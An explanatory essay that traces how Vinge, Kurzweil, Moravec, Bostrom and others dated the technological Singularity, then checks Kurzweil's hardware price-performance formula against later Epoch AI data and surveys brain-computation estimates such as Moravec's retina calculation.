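# The near-term Singularity: how futurists dated it and argued that its period had already begun

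## What the Singularity writers claimed, and when they said it would come

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines, or people with technologically enhanced minds, become more intelligent than ordinary humans and begin to cause change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The idea developed in the second half of the twentieth century among mathematicians, computer scientists and science fiction writers. Its two best-known advocates are Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author. Both predicted that the Singularity would come within a few decades, and both gave dates.

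Writers usually gave those dates as a range of years in which they expected the event. Some argued that this period had already begun, so that their readers were living in the last stretch of ordinary human history. They differed considerably in what they meant by that and in what event they were dating.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

The word first appears in roughly this sense in an obituary. The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Beyond that point human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The remark takes up one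 sentence, in a passage about von Neumann's conversation and his worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. It contains no date and no thinking machine. It is also Ulam's paraphrase, from a memoir whose first draft, as Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, he had written "in haste". (Ulam adds that von Neumann forecast the events leading to the Second World War remarkably well, and then wrongly expected another calamity almost as soon as it ended.)

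The idea of the ultraintelligent machine came from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the resulting self-reinforcing sequence an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, which had about thirty-five years left, but nobody had built one when the century ended. Good presented his conclusions as primarily his own opinions.

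### Vinge's window

Vinge connected the word "singularity" with machines more intelligent than people. In a 2001 interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. His short column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine, was his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", as he put it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He wrote that people would "soon create intelligences greater than our own", and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. In mathematics, as SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry explains, a singularity is a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. Physicists' models of black holes contain such a point. Vinge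 used the term for a point where forecasting fails, and he complained in 1983, partly as a novelist, that a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

"Soon" became a number ten years later, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four routes by which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

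- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the natural human intellect.

He saw the number of routes as another reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and he based his date mainly on the steady trend in hardware. He predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years and wrote in the abstract that "shortly after, the human era will be ended."

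Charles Platt, also a science fiction writer, pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the past thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated in any year, so its deadline never has to arrive. Vinge accepted the point and gave specific dates, writing that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

The answer is better than the original thirty-year claim because someone can check it, but it is still imprecise. Thirty years from 1993 is 2023, and the window extends seven years beyond that. He also attaches no probability to "surprised", so it is unclear how much it would count against him if 2030 passed without the event. The window covers the creation of a superhuman intelligence, by any of the four routes, and the upheaval comes afterwards, perhaps "a month or two (or a day or two)" later.

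Vinge annotated his 1993 paper in 2003 and called its range of years still reasonable. The annotated version appeared as Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*. The range began two years after he wrote the comments, so events had not yet tested it, but the comments show that he had not changed his mind after a decade. He also wrote that people might build powerful enough hardware but never learn to organise it into something that behaves in a superhuman way. The 1993 text had missed this argument, which he now thought was the strongest against his view.

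In his 2003 comments, Vinge also distinguished two speeds for the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level machines to far superhuman ones. A "hard" takeoff lasts a few hundred hours and would be very difficult to plan for. A "soft" takeoff lasts decades, perhaps more than a century. Vinge did not say which kind he expected within the window.

### Three meanings of one word

By the late 1990s, people who expected "the Singularity" did not always agree on what it was. The economist Robin Hanson tried to settle the question by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, found at least three separate ideas in the term. Verticality is the claim that technological progress becomes so fast that its curve turns almost straight up.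 Superintelligence is the claim that somebody creates a greater-than-human mind. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody before the event can foresee what will follow it.

The three need not occur together. If superhuman machines arrived and progress turned vertical, but people had foreseen the results fairly well, one could say either that a Singularity had occurred and Vinge was mistaken about its nature, or that none had occurred. Bostrom thought the question was purely verbal but worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

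Bostrom disliked making unpredictability part of the definition. In an email, Bostrom (1997) pointed out an odd consequence of defining the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. It would never happen for anyone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction, however explosive the change. In Hanson's discussion the following year, he added the practical objection that people who believed nothing could be known about what came after the Singularity would have no reason to try to bring about a good outcome, because they could not anticipate the effects of their actions.

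Vinge seems to have believed all three claims, but he considered superhumanity the central one. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote in 1993, and he distinguished his view from von Neumann's remark because von Neumann appeared to be thinking of ordinary progress. Unpredictability follows from superhumanity, because people would no longer be doing the inventing. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, Vinge said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

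Kurzweil's central thesis, the law of accelerating returns, holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) therefore defined the Singularity as "technological change so rapid and so profound" that it ruptures human history. He acknowledged that the mathematics contains no rupture, since growth rates stay finite throughout, but said that today's limited minds would perceive one. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), ended with the prospect of machines more intelligent than people, and he recalled finding it difficult to see beyond that point. A decade later, he thought that people have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about what comes next.

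They also disagreed about what would happen to humans. Vinge thought the kind of machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, and that humans might go extinct. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, so that civilisation after the Singularity would still be human.

These differences affect the dates. Kurzweil's own summary of his 2005 book, *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), describes the Singularity as "a future period". It predicts strong AI, meaning computers whose thinking exceeds that of humans, around 2029, and machine intelligence that vastly exceeds biological intelligence by the mid-2040s. The 2029 event would already be the Singularity by Vinge's definition, and it falls one year before the end of his window. Kurzweil kept the name for something about sixteen years later. Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045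 therefore refer to different events, and the gap between them does not show that Kurzweil was more cautious. The two men nearly agree on when superhuman machines will arrive.

### What each writer dated

Many of the best-known dates are for hardware parity, not the arrival of intelligent machines. Hardware parity is the point at which a computer performs as many calculations per second as a human brain is estimated to perform.

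Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did more than anyone to make hardware parity the milestone that futurists tried to date. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce a powerful enough computer in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s his estimate was about twenty years, given funding like that of the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he had stopped counting on special funding and asked when falling prices alone would make such a computer affordable. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that one would be available for $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030. The early dates assumed funding that never came, so they were not simply wrong, but someone who remembered only the numbers would have seen the target recede as Platt described.

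A date for hardware is also easily turned into a date for human-level minds. LibraryThing's entry for *Mind Children* describes Moravec as believing that "within forty years" machines will achieve human equivalence, in their capacity to reason and in other respects. His 2004 account of the same forecast covers only operations per second and their price. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) likewise limited his prediction to hardware, saying that the necessary machines would be cheap in the 2020s.

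In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated that the hardware for human-level AI would probably exist at some point between 2004 and 2024, depending on how much computing the brain turns out to need. He separately outlined a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because one could also make a case against, and that all things considered he put the probability of superhuman AI by that date below 50 per cent.

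Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer and critic, gave dates for the Singularity itself, which he called "the Spike". In his 1997 book of that title, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he wrote that it was expected "around 2050, or maybe even 2030". A year later, in his contribution to Hanson's discussion, he gave the early date as 2020. He presented these years as other people's expectations and warned that the timing was still hard to estimate.

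Kurzweil's dates became more precise from book to book. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) gave 2019 as the year when $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain. The 2001 essay moved that milestone to 2023 and added 2049 as the year when $1,000 would buy the computing power of the whole human race. A blog post, A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way's *Ray Kurzweil* (2004), lists both dates. In a section headed "Setting a Date for the Singularity", *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises his reasoning, which is that the computing capacity people produce each year in the 2040s will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He has stood by his dates of 2029 and 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and that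 human and machine intelligence will merge by 2045.

| Writer and year | Event dated | Date given | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, leading to an intelligence explosion | Before the end of the twentieth century | "More probable than not" |
| Moravec, 1988 | Hardware parity in a $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 | Projection of falling costs |
| Vinge, 1993 | Singularity: greater-than-human intelligence by any of four routes | 2005 to 2030 | "Surprised" if outside the range |
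| Broderick, 1997–98 | Singularity | About 2050; perhaps 2030 (1997) or 2020 (1998) | Reported as others' expectation |
| Moravec, 1998 | Hardware parity in cheap machines | 2020s | Projection at the current pace |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Hardware parity; superhuman AI | 2004 to 2024; by about 2033 | Hardware likely; superhuman AI under 50 per cent (2008) |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Hardware parity for $1,000 | 2019 | Projection |
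| Kurzweil, 2001 | Hardware parity for $1,000; computing power of the whole human race for $1,000 | 2023; 2049 | Projection |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Machine that exceeds human thinking; Singularity | 2029; 2045 | Firm dates |

Five of the nine dated forecasts in the table are wholly or partly about hardware. A computer could meet the hardware forecasts on schedule without doing anything intelligent, so whether they come true is only indirect evidence about the Singularity.

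The table also shows a cluster of dates between about 2020 and 2033, but the writers did not work independently. Vinge's 1993 paper cites Moravec for the hardware trend. Bostrom took the lower of his two brain estimates from Moravec. Kurzweil's 2005 acknowledgements name Moravec and Broderick among the book's expert readers, along with Max More, a philosopher who had also written for Hanson's discussion. The agreement between the dates is worth something, but a good part of it comes from writers reusing the same calculation.

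The circle was small and not mainly academic. It included writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate from real science and who, Vinge reported, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". It also included the Extropians email list, a forum for people who wanted technology to extend human life and ability. Bostrom's 1997 objection appeared there, and Hanson's discussion moved there for two weeks of open debate in September 1998. In February 2001 a subscriber pasted in Kurzweil's essay for fear that it might vanish from the web (Molloy 2001). The ideas reached a wider public through magazines such as *Omni*, *Wired* and *Whole Earth Review*, and then through Kurzweil's books. *Kurzweil's law* (2001) describes his 1999 book as a best-seller that revived a long-languishing debate about machine intelligence.

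### Three ways for a window to be open

Someone who says the window has opened may mean only that the stated years have begun. Vinge's window opened in this sense on 1 January 2005, and at the end of 2026 it has four years left to run. The starting year of any forecast eventually arrives, whether or not anything else in the world changes.

A stronger claim is that the preconditions are already in place. Bostrom made a version of this claim in October 2005, in a postscript to his paper. IBM's Blue Gene/L, then the fastest supercomputer, had reached 260 trillion operations per second, which exceeded Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion for the brain. The comparison depends on the estimate, since the same computer fell short of the higher figure in Bostrom's own paper, 100,000 trillion, by a factor of nearly 400. A precondition can also be met long before anything follows from it, and Bostrom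 remarked in the same postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred in recent years.

The strongest claim is that the runaway process is already under way. For the fifteenth anniversary of his 2005 book, Kurzweil reissued an essay in *3 essays on the technological future* under the title "We are entering the singularity". This is easier to assert under his definition than under Vinge's. Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a period of very rapid change, so people can be in its early years without any single event to mark the start. In 2006 he was already describing a genetics revolution in its "early stages" as one of three revolutions that would usher in the period. For Vinge, the Singularity is the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence, so the process can't begin until such an intelligence exists. He listed symptoms that people might notice beforehand,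 such as machines taking over higher and higher-level jobs, but he considered these signs that the event was getting closer.

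## The argument from computing trends

Vinge and Kurzweil both based their dates for the Singularity on the steady improvement of computers. To turn such a trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a measure of computing power, fits a curve to its past values, chooses a threshold, and finds the year the curve crosses it. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the disagreement is about which measure, curve and threshold to use.

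Vinge took these steps informally. In 1993 he wrote that hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve in the last few decades", but he printed no formula. His threshold was hardware parity, and he reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, agreed with Moravec that it was ten to forty years away. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 fits just inside the resulting range of 2002 to 2032, though he did not spell out the connection.

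He also described what would count as evidence against his prediction. If single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate increasingly complex chip design.

### Moore's law and the 49 machines

The best-known hardware trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described the trend in 1965, when the doubling took about a year. He revised the period to two years in 1975.

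In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argued that transistor counts are too narrow a measure, because engineers also speed up computers in other ways, such as designing processors that work on several instructions at once. He instead used price-performance, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in constant dollars, which let him include machines without transistors. He plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers, going back to the electromechanical machines used in the 1890 US census.

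Kurzweil's points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. By his reading, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The growth had also continued through five kinds of hardware, which he called paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the only one that Moore's law covers.

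The chart is good evidence that computing became exponentially cheaper for a century, and that the trend did not depend on any one technology. It is weaker evidence for the upward bend, which depends on the early machines. These are hard to compare with later ones because an adding machine and a microprocessor do not perform the same kind of calculation.

### The law of accelerating returns as an equation

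Kurzweil put the feedback behind his law of accelerating returns into equations with two quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

V = C₁·W and dW/dt = C₂·V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁·C₂·W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so V doubles at fixed intervals. That is an ordinary Moore's law, and it can't explain why the doubling time shrank. Kurzweil therefore adds N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumes that N grows exponentially too, at some rate g. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V:

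dW/dt = k·e^(g·t)·W

The growth rate of W is now k·e^(g·t), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is a true double exponential, with one exponential inside the exponent of another:

W = W₀·exp[(k/g)·(e^(g·t) − 1)]

The essay contains a different solution, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this is the same as Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). With t² in the exponent, the growth rate rises by the same amount every year, not by the same percentage, so this is not a double exponential. The slip did not affect Kurzweil's dates, because he took them from a separate formula that he had fitted to the data:

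log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

This formula is a double exponential, but it fits badly with the feedback model meant to explain it. The model's inner exponential represents the growth of spending. In the fitted formula, that term grows by a factor of 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, per century, which is about 1.2 per cent a year. Spending on computing grew far faster than that in the twentieth century. The dates therefore come from extending a curve, and the model gives them little support.

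Small changes in the model's assumptions also change whether computing power becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had tried similar equations two years earlier. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W, and that computers do all the work of adding knowledge. The solution is V = −1/t, which becomes infinite when t reaches zero. If power is only proportional to knowledge, as Kurzweil later assumed, it grows exponentially but stays finite. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, it again becomes infinite in a finite time.

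Moravec found the cases between those last two hard to analyse, but any exponent above one produces an infinity at a finite date. He considered V = e^W "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Whether the equations contain a singularity thus depends on an exponent that is very hard to measure.

### Reading off 2023 and 2049

For the human brain, Kurzweil used a threshold of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he obtained by multiplying rough figures for neurons, connections and signalling speed. The logarithm of that number is 16.30. Adding 11.00 and dividing by 6.00 gives 4.55, and 3.4 raised to the power 1.238 equals 4.55. The year is therefore 1900 plus 123.8, or late 2023. For the whole human race he assumed ten billion brains, or 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the same steps lead to early 2049. (The essay is not entirely consistent.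 Elsewhere in it, he expects personal computers to match the brain "by around 2020".)

Kurzweil pointed out that errors in the brain estimate change the date little. With a threshold ten times lower, the formula gives a date only three years earlier. Errors in the growth rate matter much more. The formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in the year 2000, which is 23 doublings short of the threshold. $1,000 buys enough computing to match a brain in 2023 if price-performance doubles every year, but not until 2046 if it doubles every two years.

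The 2023 date also depends on what counts as a calculation. For the years from 2000 onwards, Kurzweil assumed "neural net connection calculations", simple operations that he expected specialised hardware to perform at least 100 times more cheaply than an ordinary processor. He estimated that this assumption made the date about six years earlier, so without it the date would be about 2029. The fitted formula has no hundredfold jump in 2000, and Kurzweil does not explain in the essay how he included the assumption.

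### How the 2005 book reached 2045

To date the Singularity itself in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil needed a threshold beyond hardware parity. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and people to be spending about $10¹² a year on computing by then. That is a billion purchases of $1,000 each, so one year's new computers would perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as many as all living human brains.

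Kurzweil thought this change would not yet be profound enough to count as the Singularity. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's production would then reach 10³⁵, giving the billionfold margin on which he based his date of 2045.

The calculation gives no reason to choose a billion as the threshold. AI Impacts saw no reason why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the book's twentieth anniversary, points out that Kurzweil does not explain why he chose a billion instead of a million or a trillion. At the growth rates in the book, a threshold of a million would make the date roughly four to six years earlier. AI Impacts also noticed that he compares all living brains with one year's production of computers, when he should use the total stock of computers, but this matters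 little if computers last only a few years.

The growth rates are a bigger problem. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about thirteen years takes thirty doublings, or one every five months. Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s extends to 10²⁰, but starting there still requires a doubling every eight months. By his own 2001 formula, the full increase from 10¹⁷ would take almost 23 years.

Some independent evidence supports acceleration up to that time. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites a 2011 study by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, who estimated that the world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000, and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. If that acceleration continued, yearly production would reach 10³⁵ by the mid-2040s, as Kurzweil predicted. But these totals rise when people buy more computers as well as when computers get cheaper, so they aren't a direct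 test of the price-performance curve.

### What $1,000 has bought since

In 2023, $1,000 did not buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Even Kurzweil's own data fell short by about two orders of magnitude, according to *Halfway to the Singularity*. The most cost-effective machine he lists for that year is a Google AI chip, the TPU v5e. In a 2024 TED talk, he gave a figure of 130 billion calculations per second for a Google computer, NAB Amplify reported. His chart gives that figure per dollar, so $1,000 bought about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

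Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has measured the average performance per dollar of AI chips. For each quarter, it divides the combined peak performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them, in 2025 dollars. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so that using shorter, less precise numbers doesn't in itself raise the measured performance. Performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ at the start of 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. Dividing these figures by eight gives operations per second per dollar on 8-bit numbers, a common format in AI.

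| Date and hardware | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's 2001 formula | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023, average AI chip (Epoch AI) | 7 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | About 170-fold |
| 2023, best machine (Kurzweil) | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | About 120-fold |
| Late 2025, average AI chip (Epoch AI) | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | About 600-fold |
| Late 2025, Google's TPU v6e (Epoch AI) | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | About 230-fold |
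| Late 2026, average AI chip if Epoch AI's trend held | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | About 900-fold |

Counting 16-bit operations would halve Epoch AI's figures, and counting 4-bit operations would double them. Converting to 2001 dollars would nearly double them. None of these adjustments comes close to closing the gap. Kurzweil's hundredfold allowance for neural-net calculations can't close it either, because those figures already count the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips are designed for.

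Price-performance has still grown quickly. Epoch AI's best estimate is 49 per cent a year since 2023, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. At that rate, $1,000 spent on average AI chips will buy Kurzweil's original brain figure in about 2037, fourteen years later than he predicted. In 2045 it will buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second, less than a hundred-millionth of the 10²⁶ in the 2005 book. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ as the most likely range for 2045.

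Other measures give somewhat different rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a doubling time of 2.1 years for the graphics chips (GPUs) used in machine learning. The chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out electricity and cooling costs. Modern AI training mostly uses shorter numbers, so a 32-bit chart misses part of the improvement. A chart that switches to shorter numbers partway through will show extra growth, but only temporarily, because engineers can shorten a number only so many times.

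The trend is also much less smooth over short periods than over a century. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grew only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Someone who looked at only eighteen months of data could have concluded either that the trend had ended or that it was back on Kurzweil's schedule, depending on the period.

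### What Kurzweil changed in 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, after adjusting for inflation, and concludes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity." But the 2001 formula gives a gain of about 200,000 times for the same period.

He now puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, but under the formula it would have fallen to eleven months by 2023. He also describes the long-term trend as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth. In 2001, he was surprised to find that the line was not straight. His argument no longer includes the double exponential that produced the 2023 and 2049 dates, although he has kept 2045.

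The thresholds have changed too. The book lowers his working figure for the brain to 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a hundredth of what he used in 2005, and the best machine of 2023 just passes it. The Singularity is now the point when people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and expand their intelligence millions of times over. As *Halfway to the Singularity* notes, the book avoids numerical forecasts of price-performance, which makes the new argument much harder to check than the old one.

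### Why the curve fell behind

Kurzweil wrote that under Moore's law, a chip held twice as many transistors every two years, and its circuits also ran twice as fast because electrons had less distance to travel. Together, the two gains quadrupled computing power every two years, which is one doubling a year.

The gain in speed largely ended around 2005. Until then, engineers could lower the voltage as they shrank transistors, so a chip ran faster without getting hotter. But they could not lower it much further without the transistors leaking current, and a faster clock then meant an overheated chip. Desktop processors reached almost 4 billion cycles per second in 2004, and twenty years later the fastest ran at about 6 billion. Without the doubling of speed, Kurzweil's arithmetic leaves one doubling every two years, which is close to what Epoch AI has measured.

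The stall came around the time when Vinge said a levelling-off would count against his prediction, but it differed somewhat from the sign he had described. Heat caused it, rather than a failure to automate chip design, and only one part of computer performance levelled off. Manufacturers kept adding transistors and used them to do many calculations at once. This suited neural networks, which mostly do very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions.

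### Growth by spending

The computing power used for AI has grown much faster than price-performance because companies have spent much more on it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth in computing used to train leading language models at a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying these two factors gives about 5.2, close to the reported 5. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth.

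Chips have become more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Kurzweil's formula gives a nearly 800-fold improvement over the same nine years. Some of the difference may reflect demand rather than engineering, since Nvidia can charge a high margin while customers compete for its chips.

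Cheaper calculations have not always made AI cheaper to use. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of running AI benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, because larger models and longer reasoning have used up the savings.

Kurzweil expected spending to grow, and in his model the growth rate of price-performance (V) rises in proportion to spending (N). Epoch AI's data show quarterly spending on AI chips rising from about $4 billion in early 2023 to about $60 billion in late 2025, roughly sixteenfold, with little visible effect on the growth rate of price-performance. This is evidence against the model's prediction, though an imperfect test of it, since AI chips are only part of all computing and research takes years to reach a product.

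Some of Kurzweil's milestones hold up better if expensive machines count. He expected supercomputers to match his figure for the brain by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia did so in 2012. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that is roughly 75,000 times his original figure for a brain. Anyone who defines the precondition as brain-scale hardware that a large company can obtain can say it was met years ago, even though a $1,000 computer still falls far short.

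His forecast for the early 2030s may also prove more accurate than his price forecasts. At the late-2025 rate, a year's sales of AI chips would add about 4 × 10²² operations per second. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and if that continued, annual production would reach his figure for the whole human race in about 2034. But if price-performance kept to its present trend, that year's chips would cost about $20 trillion, or a sixth of current annual world output. Unlike growth from falling prices, growth from higher spending is limited by how much money buyers have.

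### The S-curve dispute

Critics of exponential forecasts had long argued that such growth always ends. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply exponentially until they run short of food and space. Their numbers follow an S-curve, which is almost flat, then steep, then flat again. The critics expected computing to follow the same path, so a forecaster who extended the steep part would be badly wrong.

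Kurzweil accepted that exponential growth in any single technology levels off. He predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. But he argued that a new paradigm takes over as the old one flattens, so a series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. This had already happened at least four times. He also argued that technology differs from rabbits in its resources, because each generation of tools helps make the next, and that the physical limits of matter and energy would not matter until after the twenty-first century.

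In *The Singularity*, a talk published by the website Edge, Kurzweil also said that the next computing paradigm, the sixth, would be massively parallel computing in three dimensions, like the brain. He expected it in fifteen or twenty years. He was right about parallel computing, which modern AI chips use. Chips have become only partly three-dimensional. Manufacturers stack memory, and sometimes processors, in layers, but they still make the calculating circuits mostly as flat pieces of silicon. The carbon nanotubes he expected have not replaced silicon.

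The history of five paradigms does answer the crude form of the objection. Someone who had predicted in 1950 that computing would stop improving when vacuum tubes stopped shrinking would have been wrong, even though tubes did stop shrinking. But four past successions do not show that the next will come on time. The theory does not specify how long the gap between two paradigms can last, or how much growth may slow in the meantime.

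The reply is hard to test because a defender can always say that the slow growth of the past twenty years is the flat end of one S-curve and that a new technology will restore the trend. That could be true, but the 2001 formula gives a value for every year, so the longer the delay, the more the new technology has to make up. To return to the curve by the start of 2030, price-performance would have to improve more than ten-thousandfold in about three years.

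### What a hardware trend can date

Forecasters can use a hardware trend to estimate when a given amount of computing will become affordable. Kurzweil recalls that in 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the Perceptron, told him that networks with many layers might overcome its limits. For decades, such networks needed more computing power than anyone could afford. By Kurzweil's figures, price-performance improved about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016, and researchers got many-layered networks to work. People who followed the hardware trend had better reason to expect this than people who judged neural networks by their results in 1970.

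The trend in computing power did not show which methods would produce human-level intelligence, or how much computing those methods would need. Vinge thought that creating such intelligence was unlikely before hardware matched the brain's power. He also expected the software to take many false starts, in which case intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The date when hardware matches the brain is then roughly the earliest plausible date for these machines, and the trend sets no latest date. Kurzweil agreed in 2001 that hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition".

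He needed a second trend to get from hardware to a date for intelligence. In the 2005 book, he argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain-scan databases were doubling every year, so researchers would understand the brain well enough to copy its methods by the end of the 2020s. As AI Impacts observed, he did not compare the pace of this progress with that of hardware, so the argument does not show that the software would be ready in time. Developers have since produced capable AI mainly by training large networks on data, without a detailed map of the brain. If machines do reach human level by 2029, as he predicted, they will have done so by a different method from the one he expected.

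Hardware trends are least useful for showing that a runaway process has begun. In Kurzweil's model, computers have been helping to improve computers since the start of his chart, so the model gives no date when the feedback began. A new and stronger feedback should cause a lasting fall in the doubling time, but Epoch AI's figures for price-performance since 2023 do not yet show such a fall. The estimated doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, a range that includes the earlier estimate of 2.1 years. Even 1.4 years is longer than the one-year doubling time that Kurzweil reported in 2001.

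## The argument from estimates of the brain

A hardware trend gives a date only when it has a threshold to cross. The Singularity writers took their threshold from neuroscience, because the human brain is the only thing known to produce human intelligence. A brain does not execute instructions, so nobody can measure its calculations per second directly. Moravec estimated them by comparing a small piece of the nervous system with computer programs that do a similar job. Kurzweil and Bostrom multiplied the number of connections in the brain by how often each one acts.

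### Moravec's retina

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs already did comparable work.

A human retina has about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre covers one patch of the image and signals an edge or a movement there. Moravec reckoned that the retina processes about ten such images a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So matching the retina takes:

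1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The retina's processing is equivalent to 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

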